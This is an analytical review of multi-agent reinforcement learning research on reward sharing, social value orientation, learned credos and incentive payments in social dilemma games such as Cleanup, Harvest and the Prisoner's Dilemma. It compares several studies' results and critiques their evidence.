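McKee and colleagues compared mixed and uniform populations in Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which a patch of apples never grows back once its last apple is eaten. Agents had target angles between 0° (self-interest) and 90° (altruism). Each population had 30 agents, and five chosen at random played in each episode.

In each uniform population, all 30 agents had the same target, and there were four populations for each of three targets. For each mixed population, McKee and colleagues drew the 30 targets from a normal distribution with an average between 15° and 75°. They trained 16 populations for each average. The table gives average total reward and equality.

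| Population | HarvestPatch reward | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup reward | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, average 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
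| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

In Cleanup, mixed populations with an average of 75° earned more than three times as much reward as uniform altruists and divided it far more equally. In HarvestPatch, they earned less than the altruists but again divided the reward much more equally. Median returns were higher in mixed populations in both games, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. McKee and colleagues concluded that diversity leads agents to learn more general, better-performing policies.

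The evidence for diversity itself is weaker than these figures suggest, because the uniform and mixed populations also had different average targets. No uniform population had a target of 75°, so the mixed populations' success at that average may come from the target rather than the mixture. A target of 90° is met only when the agent earns nothing itself, whereas a target of 75° is met when the others average 3.7 times the agent's own reward, which gives it a reason to eat some apples. The comparison of medians has the same flaw. In Cleanup, mixed populations with averages below 60° earned almost nothing, so most of the mixed populations' advantage must come from those with averages of 60° and 75°.

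Mixed and uniform populations share only one average target, 45°. At that average, the mixed populations earned 15% more in HarvestPatch, a difference well within the variation between runs, and both kinds failed in Cleanup. A fairer test of diversity is to keep the average fixed and widen the spread of targets. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread slightly raised the median return of populations with high averages (p = 0.03). McKee and colleagues found no significant effect in Cleanup.

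These experiments also provide little evidence about exploitation, because the targets varied little within each population. Their standard deviation was at most 11.3°, so a population with an average of 45° contained hardly any agents close to pure self-interest or pure altruism.

### Who does the cleaning

Equality was low among the uniform altruists because agents specialised, with a few collecting the apples against their own preference. McKee and colleagues consider this a failure to learn general policies, and their random grouping of agents explains why. A specialist keeps to its role even when an episode brings together five agents of the same kind. In Radke and colleagues' populations, the same six agents always played together, so a specialist could rely on the others to fill the remaining roles.

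McKee and colleagues examined how preferences affected behaviour in one successful mixed population from each game, with an average target of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°. The more altruistic agents, those with higher targets, did more of the work that benefits everyone. In Cleanup, they cleaned more and left for the river while more apples were still in view. In HarvestPatch, they kept further away from other agents and more often spared the last apple in a patch.

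This division of labour suggests that selfish agents may do less harm in Cleanup than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where every defection reduces the total, because some agents in Cleanup have to pick the apples. In a population of two fully sharing and four self-interested agents, the self-interested agents have an incentive to pick apples, and the sharing agents have one to clean for as long as cleaning increases the total harvest. These incentives favour two cleaners and four pickers, the best arrangement in Radke and colleagues' experiments. If the credos are preferences and not transfers, the cleaners would have no apples, so the population could be both highly productive and exploitative.

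McKee and colleagues cite a similar idea from interdependence theory, that when one person acts for another's benefit, the second often does better by accepting the help than by trying to be equally selfless.

### Learning from partners with fixed preferences

A population of varied agents could also serve as training partners for a newcomer. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* tested this in four games. In the three two-player games, the partners had angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° in the linear formula for social value orientation. Their policies were fixed after training, and a self-interested newcomer then learned to play against them. Finally, the newcomer played with partners it had not encountered before.

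In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the newcomer learned to defect against everyone. Each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 5 and the cooperator 0. With these rewards, an agent should cooperate with a defector if its angle is above 14°, and with a cooperator if its angle is above 34°. The partners at 60° and 75° therefore always cooperated, and those at −15° and 0° always defected. Defecting was the newcomer's best response to all four, so playing with the generous partners taught it only to exploit them.

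In the stag hunt, the best response depends on the partner, and the newcomer learned to hunt with partners that hunted and to play safe with those that didn't. As in Peysakhovich and Lerer's stag hunt, an agent that cares about its partner can hunt with less confidence that the partner will hunt too. A self-interested agent needs to be 50% confident, compared with 18% for an agent at 60° and 11% at 75°. The competitive agent at −15° needs 68%.

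The table shows newcomers' scores with unfamiliar partners, scaled so that the best agent in each test scores 1 and the worst scores 0. In the fourth game, Externality Mushrooms, five players choose between mushrooms that reward the eater and mushrooms that reward others.

| Game | Newcomer trained with mixed partners | Newcomer trained with self-interested partners | Self-interested agent without this extra training |
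|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Chicken | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Mixed partners gave a small advantage in the stag hunt, a negligible one in Externality Mushrooms and a disadvantage in the other two games. When newcomers also trained against earlier, less skilled versions of their partners, the mixed group did worse in all four games. With three training runs per method, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The paper's claim that such diversity helps agents deal with strangers in some situations has little support outside the stag hunt.

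Many of the unfamiliar partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma played tit-for-tat, cooperating until the other player defected and then defecting in return. None of the training partners did this, so the newcomer had no reason to learn that defecting can lower its own reward.

### Random and uncertain weights

Baker wanted agents to cooperate without being open to exploitation. He argued that training only cooperative agents is risky, because they never see defection and nobody can predict how they will react to it. His agents instead joined new random groups in every episode, some with a single member, and received new random weights on each other's reward. Each agent saw only a noisy version of the weights and knew how noisy it was, so when it couldn't tell whether another agent was friend or foe, it had to judge by that agent's behavior.

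For testing, Baker set all sharing to zero and gave the agents this information. The random weights were therefore used only in training, and the trained agents played for their own environment reward.

The two-player game was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 4 and c = 2, in which each round had a 90% chance of leading to another. Agents saw both players' previous actions and had a memory. Even selfish agents can sustain cooperation here, because against a partner that stops cooperating for good after one betrayal, defecting from the start earns 4 once, while cooperating earns 2 per round for an average of ten rounds. But selfish learners usually settle on mutual defection before discovering this.

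Baker's selfish agents trained on random weights cooperated with each other and defected more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Uncertainty about the weights made this reciprocity more stable. Agents trained in teams that shared rewards equally never learned to reciprocate. They knew who was on each team, and therefore whose reward counted, so they had no need to watch what others did.

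In a three-agent version, Baker tested whether agents also learned from watching others play. One agent sat out until the last round while a fixed program played against the third. When the agent then faced the program, which it had never played, it defected much more often if the program had been defecting. Agents trained without uncertainty didn't learn this. In a harder test, an agent had to distinguish a partner it had cooperated with earlier from a constant defector. It succeeded only partly, cooperating with the earlier partner up to 60% more often in some runs.

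### Coalitions and their victims

Baker also found that agents formed coalitions without being assigned to teams. In Prisoner's Buddy, five agents each choose another agent or sit out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 each. An agent whose choice isn't returned loses 2, and the agent it chose gains 1. Selfish agents formed no pairs and earned nothing. Agents trained on random weights formed pairs that mostly lasted the whole episode, leaving one of the five without a partner.

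In Oasis, a simulated physical world, three agents needed food to survive and could attack each other, but there was enough food for only two. Agents trained on random weights earned more reward on average and died less often than selfish ones. But with enough uncertainty in training, two agents joined forces to keep the third away from the food, and the third suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode.

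Baker also reports cooperative outcomes in Cleanup and Harvest, but cautions that the method is not a complete solution. The Oasis agents needed millions of episodes and still did worse than agents trained in a fixed team of two against one. All the experiments used small groups. Reciprocity can also fail when two agents playing tit-for-tat get stuck retaliating after a single mistake.

### Agents that choose their teams

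Baker's agents formed coalitions through their behaviour but could not change the rule for sharing reward. In *Agents Incorporating Identity and Dynamic Teams in Social Dilemmas*, Tilbury and Hoey (2022) proposed a version of Cleanup in which agents could take actions to create, join or leave teams of any size. Teammates would share all reward equally. Some agents would be better at cleaning and others at picking, but each would have to learn which it did better. The paper presents a preliminary design and reports no results.

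Tilbury and Hoey expected teams to let good cleaners clean full-time, since a cleaner on its own must pick apples to earn anything. They were unsure whether agents could learn to form such teams. Differences in talent might even make the dilemma worse at first, because good pickers have more to gain from staying in the orchard.

Whether such a team would last depends on its pickers. Suppose a fraction q of the members clean and the rest pick equal amounts. Each picker then gives up a fraction q of its harvest to the cleaners. A picker gains by leaving unless its own harvest would then fall by more than q, which is a half in a team with one cleaner and one picker, and a third in a team with two cleaners and four pickers. The harvest would fall that far only if the cleaners responded to the lost reward by cleaning less. Learning agents may take many episodes to respond, and a picker could profit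 from leaving in the meantime. Tilbury and Hoey planned to vary how often agents could switch teams and to lock them into a team after a certain time, which would limit the incentive to leave.

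## Agents that learn their own weights

A designer can let agents change how much they share with their team instead of letting them leave it. Radke and Tilbury built such agents in 2023, and Tilbury and Radke reported further experiments in 2025. Both studies used Cleanup with six agents in three teams of two. The earlier search over fixed credos took 168 training runs, even though it covered only populations whose agents all had the same credo. If each of the six agents can have any of the 21 credos, there are about 86 million combinations, too many to test one by one.

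### Two policies in one agent

Each agent has two policies that learn at different speeds. The behavioural policy is a PPO network that chooses a move in Cleanup at every timestep. The credo policy acts once every 96 episodes, or 96,000 timesteps, and sets the reward weights used to train the behavioural policy. The behavioural policy doesn't observe these weights, so a new credo affects it only by changing the rewards it receives for the same events.

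The credo policy uses Q-learning, the method behind DQN, with a table of estimated returns instead of a neural network.

- Its state is the agent's current credo, one of the 21 on the grid.
- It has seven actions. Six move 0.2 from one weight to another, and the seventh leaves the credo alone. A move that would take a weight below 0 or above 1 has no effect.
- Its reward is the agent's own mean credo-based reward over the next 96 episodes.

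Each agent's credo policy picks a random action 20% of the time. In the 320 million timesteps of the 2023 experiment, it made about 3,300 decisions, an average of 23 for each combination of state and action. That is little experience to learn from when the other five agents are changing their credos too. At least one of the six agents chose its action at random in about three quarters of rounds.

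### Sharing when credos differ

The original formula creates or destroys reward when agents have different credos, so Radke and Tilbury changed how the common pots, here called pools, are divided. Each agent still pays in shares φ and ω of its environment reward, but it draws from each pool in proportion to its own weight instead of equally:

credo-based reward = ψ × own reward + (φ / sum of the team's φ) × team pool + (ω / sum of everyone's ω) × population pool

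Suppose a picker with the credo (0.8, 0.2, 0) earns a reward of 1, and its teammate, a cleaner with the credo (0, 1, 0), earns nothing. The picker keeps 0.8 and puts 0.2 into the team pool. The two team weights add to 1.2, so the picker gets a sixth of the pool and the cleaner five sixths. The picker ends up with 0.833 and the cleaner with 0.167, which add to the 1 the picker earned. When all credos are the same, the rule gives the same result as the original formula.

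An agent with no income gains by declaring a high φ, because it contributes nothing to the pool and draws more out of it. With a φ of 0.2, the cleaner in the example would get only 0.1. More generally, if nobody changes their behaviour, an agent gains by raising its φ when it earns less than its teammates' average income, weighted by their φ, and loses when it earns more. Insurers have a similar problem when the people most likely to claim buy the most cover.

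The rule also makes sharing mutual, because the team pool gives any two teammates the same effective weight on each other's reward. That weight is the product of their φ values divided by the team's total φ, so it is zero if either φ is zero. The population pool works the same way with ω.

This stops a self-interested agent from exploiting a fully sharing one, which the original formula allowed. If they are the only two agents, the sharing agent is alone in the pool and gets back what it put in, so it trains on its own reward and has no reason to cooperate with a defector. But it also can't use generosity to get a selfish partner to share.

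### What the tuning agents achieved

In the 2023 experiment, all six agents began with full sharing, which Radke and Tilbury already knew to be a poor choice in Cleanup. With tuning, the agents reached 320, compared with 264 under fixed full sharing, and fell just short of the result for fixed team sharing, the credo (0, 1, 0). Their blended rewards were slightly more equal than under fixed team sharing.

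Radke and Tilbury tracked the agents' roles and credos in one of the four runs. The agents first settled into three cleaners and three pickers, as agents under fixed full sharing did. In the second half of training, one cleaner became a picker, which produced the better division of two cleaners and four pickers. That agent had earlier put some weight on itself and its team, while its teammate contributed nothing to the team pool. On another team, the cleaner kept a higher population weight and the picker a slightly higher self weight. These patterns are plausible, but one run isn't enough to establish that the credos caused the change of roles.

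The 2025 experiment again started from full sharing and ran slightly longer, for 340 million timesteps. Agents that tuned their weights earned 34.2% more than agents with fixed full sharing. Agents with fixed team sharing still earned slightly more than those that tuned, but their rewards were noticeably less equal. Tilbury and Radke don't explain why the gain was so much larger than in 2023, and they don't report the number of runs.

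They then gave the learned credos to new agents, which trained from scratch with those credos fixed. The new populations earned the highest mean reward that Tilbury and Radke had observed in Cleanup, slightly more than with fixed team sharing, and with significantly higher equality. This experiment is the more informative one because it separates the effect of the learned weights from the effect of tuning. It shows that a varied set of credos can work well from the start of training. Agents may have earned less during tuning because they kept trying random credos and sometimes trained on bad ones.

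The comparison doesn't show that the credo policy's specific weights matter. Different credos might help simply by leading some agents to clean and others to pick, in which case many other mixtures could work as well. Giving new agents random combinations of credos would be a useful control. The comparison also leaves out (0.2, 0, 0.8), one of the best fixed credos in the earlier search.

### Why self-interested tuning might help everyone

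Each credo policy tries to increase its own agent's reward, so it isn't obvious why the population should benefit. The pools preserve the total reward, so anything one agent gains by changing its credo comes from the others unless some agent's behaviour also changes. In the 2023 experiment, behaviour couldn't change immediately because the behavioural policy updated only once every 96 episodes, at the same time as the credo. The first reward a credo policy received after a change therefore reflected how the agents divided the apples, not whether the new weights were better to learn from.

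When three cleaners and three pickers share fully and the mean reward is 264, each picker collects 528 apples if they all do equally well. A picker that moves alone to the weights (0.2, 0, 0.8) raises its credo-based reward from 264 to 310, while a cleaner that makes the same move drops to 218. Pickers should therefore learn to keep some of their reward, and cleaners should learn to continue sharing. As pickers keep more, a cleaner has more reason to move to the orchard.

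That change helped this population because it had one cleaner too many, but the same pressure would harm a population with too few. It would probably also fail to help agents that start out self-interested. The first agent to put its reward into the population pool would just get that reward back, and once others joined, the agents with the highest rewards would lose by sharing.

Q-learning counts later rewards as well as immediate ones, so a credo policy could in principle learn that selfish weights eventually ruin the harvest. But its state contains only its own credo, so it can't distinguish a drop in reward caused by its own earlier choices from one caused by other agents changing theirs.

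Radke and Tilbury planned to test populations that start with self-interest, full team sharing or random credos, and then to move on to Neural MMO, where nobody knows the best division of labour. The 2025 paper still covers only Cleanup, with agents that start from full sharing. It shows that agents can improve on a bad starting point in a game where a little selfishness is known to help. Open Harvest would be a harder test, because Guo and colleagues found full sharing to be best there, but high earners would still have an incentive to share less.

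### Selecting for the individual or the group

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) tested whether selection for individual success produces concern for others. Agents received an extra reward that a small neural network calculated from the recent rewards of all five players. The agents learned their behaviour by reinforcement learning, while the networks changed more slowly through copying, random mutation and selection.

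When each agent had its own network and selection favoured the networks of agents that earned the most, the networks became selfish. Compared with agents without the networks, these agents did only moderately better in Harvest and no better in Cleanup, where both earned nothing. In another version, all five players in an episode used the same network, and selection favoured networks whose group earned the most in total. These agents did well in both games, matching Hughes and colleagues' hand-designed inequity aversion. Because the second version changed both the goal of selection and whether players shared a network, the comparison doesn't show how much each change mattered.

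Individual selection also worked when Wang and colleagues matched cooperative agents with each other. In Cleanup, for example, they ranked agents by how much they had recently cleaned and grouped those of similar rank. Matching alone didn't help, because agents also needed the networks that responded to others' rewards. The pools in the credo experiments might have a slightly similar effect, since agents that share a lot share mostly with each other. But an agent there can't choose the other five agents, and a cleaner's high φ doesn't indicate whether it will clean.

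The best networks differed between the two games. In Cleanup, it seemed enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding. The networks in Harvest had two large weights with opposite signs, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a more complex preference that also discouraged others from taking too many apples. Letting the weights adapt to each game will therefore probably work better than using one set for every game.

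With D3C, a method by Gemp and colleagues, agents can also move away from self-interest without selection on the group's reward. Each agent decides how to divide its reward among all agents and starts by keeping 99%. It then tries a small random change in this division for a random number of training steps. If its blended reward falls during the trial, the agent adjusts the division in the opposite direction. Otherwise, it leaves the division alone. Gemp and colleagues derive this rule from an upper bound on the price of anarchy that each agent can estimate from its own recent results.

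In a traffic example, four drivers each need 65 minutes until a shortcut opens. Each driver then saves time by taking the shortcut, whatever the others do, but when all four take it, the trip takes 80 minutes. Drivers using D3C kept their average trip time close to the best possible. Two agents playing Coins came close to the result of full cooperation, although they sometimes became selfish again temporarily.

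In a five-agent version of Cleanup, D3C agents earned more than self-interested agents, both in total and individually. Under full sharing, two agents always cleaned while three picked apples, whereas D3C agents took turns and all earned some apples. This is better evidence than the credo experiments that agents can move away from self-interest by tuning their own weights, though Gemp and colleagues don't claim that D3C beats full sharing, which they treat as the best possible result.

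Radke and Tilbury rightly object that D3C ignores teams. They also object that it relies on random changes, but their own credo policy explores at random too. Neither method can guarantee a good outcome. Gemp and colleagues cite the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, under which no mechanism can always be efficient, balance its budget, attract rational participants and make the desired behaviour an equilibrium all at once. D3C guarantees only the balanced budget and is designed to approximate the rest.

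### Tuning weights for the whole population

*Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) also gives each agent two policies, but the upper one, which sets the weights, learns directly to increase the sum of everyone's rewards. At every timestep, it resets the shares of the agent's reward that go to its neighbours. The lower policy sees what fractions of others' rewards the agent will receive and learns to increase the agent's own blended reward.

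One of the games Yi and colleagues tested had 20 agents and 12 sources of food. An agent received a reward of 1 for eating and 2 for attacking another agent, but the victim lost 4. The mean reward per step was 0.66 without sharing, 0.71 with fixed sharing and 0.86 with learned sharing, which was close to the estimated upper limit of 0.95. The benefit persisted when they varied the number of agents from 10 to 50.

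They also let agents control the traffic lights at 36 simulated intersections. Vehicles waited at an average of 0.58 red lights per intersection with learned sharing, compared with 0.78 without sharing and 0.80 with fixed sharing. Most agents kept less of their own reward during the two rush hours, and least during the busier one. This suggests that the best weights can change within an episode, and a credo policy that acts every 96 episodes can't adjust the weights that often.

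Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, decided against adjusting the weights at every step because they expected this to make the training reward too noisy. Their simulated cars use the angle formula for social value orientation to mix their own reward with the average reward of cars within 10 metres. Each new car draws an angle from a normal distribution and keeps it until it leaves.

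A central procedure tunes the mean and spread of that distribution. It calculates how a small change in the angles would alter the next update of the cars' policy, and how the altered policy would affect the population's average reward. During training, the mean angle rose gradually from 0°, which represents self-interest. The table gives the percentage of cars that reached their destination, averaged over eight runs.

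| Training reward | Roundabout | Intersection | Tollgate | Bottleneck | Parking lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 70.8 | 60.5 | 82.9 | 72.4 | 61.1 |
| Tuned angles | 73.7 | 79.0 | 86.1 | 79.7 | 65.0 |
| Fixed angles close to 0° | 62.4 | 70.2 | 60.5 | 71.3 | 59.1 |
| Neighbours' average only | 65.7 | 66.8 | 57.3 | 71.6 | 6.3 |
| Population's average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tuned angles did best in every environment, with the largest gain at the intersection, where cars must work out who goes first. Training on the population's average failed completely. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of linking one car's behaviour to the average reward of all cars, the same problem that full sharing causes in Cleanup. With 40 cars on the road, a car's own reward makes up only 2.5% of that average.

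But the weights may not explain all of the differences. Cars with fixed angles close to 0° should be almost the same as self-interested ones, yet they did 10 points better at the intersection and 22 points worse at the tollgate. Some other part of the training method, or chance, must have had a large effect.

A central tuner can set weights for the benefit of the whole population because it doesn't belong to any one agent. It suits a simulation or a fleet with a single owner. If the agents have different owners, each owner would have to accept weights that might reduce its own agent's reward.

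### Paying others directly

Agents can also influence each other by giving rewards for particular actions. A teammate receives its share of the reward from harvested apples whether it cleaned or stood idle, but a reward given by another agent can depend on what the teammate did. The agent can reward cleaning immediately, before any apples have grown.

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), each agent has an incentive function, a neural network that takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs a reward for each of them. The recipients add these rewards to their environment rewards and learn from the total. The agent that gave the rewards then adjusts its incentive function to increase its own environment reward, minus a penalty for the rewards it gave.

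Yang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the Escape Room game. In the two-agent version, one agent has to pull a lever, which gives it a reward of -1, so that the other can leave and receive 10. If the second agent gave the first a reward of 2 for pulling the lever, both would be better off. But if giving reward is treated as just another action in the game, ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble discovering its value, because the recipient's behaviour changes only after many updates, usually in later episodes, while the giver learns from the reward within the current one. Yang and colleagues solve this by calculating how each reward given changes the recipient's next policy update, and how that update affects the giver.

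They proved that two such agents converge to mutual cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In Cleanup, the agents found a nearly optimal division of labour, although Gemp and colleagues describe that version of the game as very restricted. The agents need to know or estimate how the others learn, which becomes difficult in large groups. In the 20-agent food game, Yi and colleagues found that agents using this method earned nothing on average, because they couldn't tell their changing neighbours apart well enough to learn whom to reward. The method also doesn't preserve the total reward, because giving a reward to another agent adds to the recipient's reward without reducing the reward that trains the giver's own behaviour.

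Another weakness is that the right payment depends on the size of the rewards. A payment of 2 covers a cost of 1, but if all rewards triple, the cost becomes 3 and the payment no longer covers it. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) therefore bases payments on differences between agents' rewards. When an agent does at least as well as it expected, it reports its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this number from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its training reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it calculated from its own.

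In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, this method swaps the rewards of an exploiter and its victim. With b = 5 and c = 1, an agent that keeps defecting against a cooperator gets −1, and the cooperator gets 5. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the other player does, and it remains so if all payoffs grow or shrink by the same factor. With more than two agents, the method can increase the total reward. If one agent earns 5 by exploiting three neighbours that earn −1 each, it drops to −1 and each neighbour rises to 5, so the total increases from 2 to 14.

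Altmann and colleagues tested the method in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins and Harvest while rewards rose steadily, jumped, decayed or fluctuated. Cooperation stayed high, dipping briefly when the fluctuating rewards came close to zero. Yang and colleagues' learned payments kept working in a four-agent version of Coins but deteriorated in the other games, and fixed payments failed in nearly every case. Sharing weights are also somewhat robust to such changes, because blended rewards grow or shrink in proportion to the rewards being blended.

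The method depends on honest reports. Each agent uses only the lowest answer it receives, so a single neighbour that exaggerates how badly it has done can impose an undeserved penalty on a cooperative agent.
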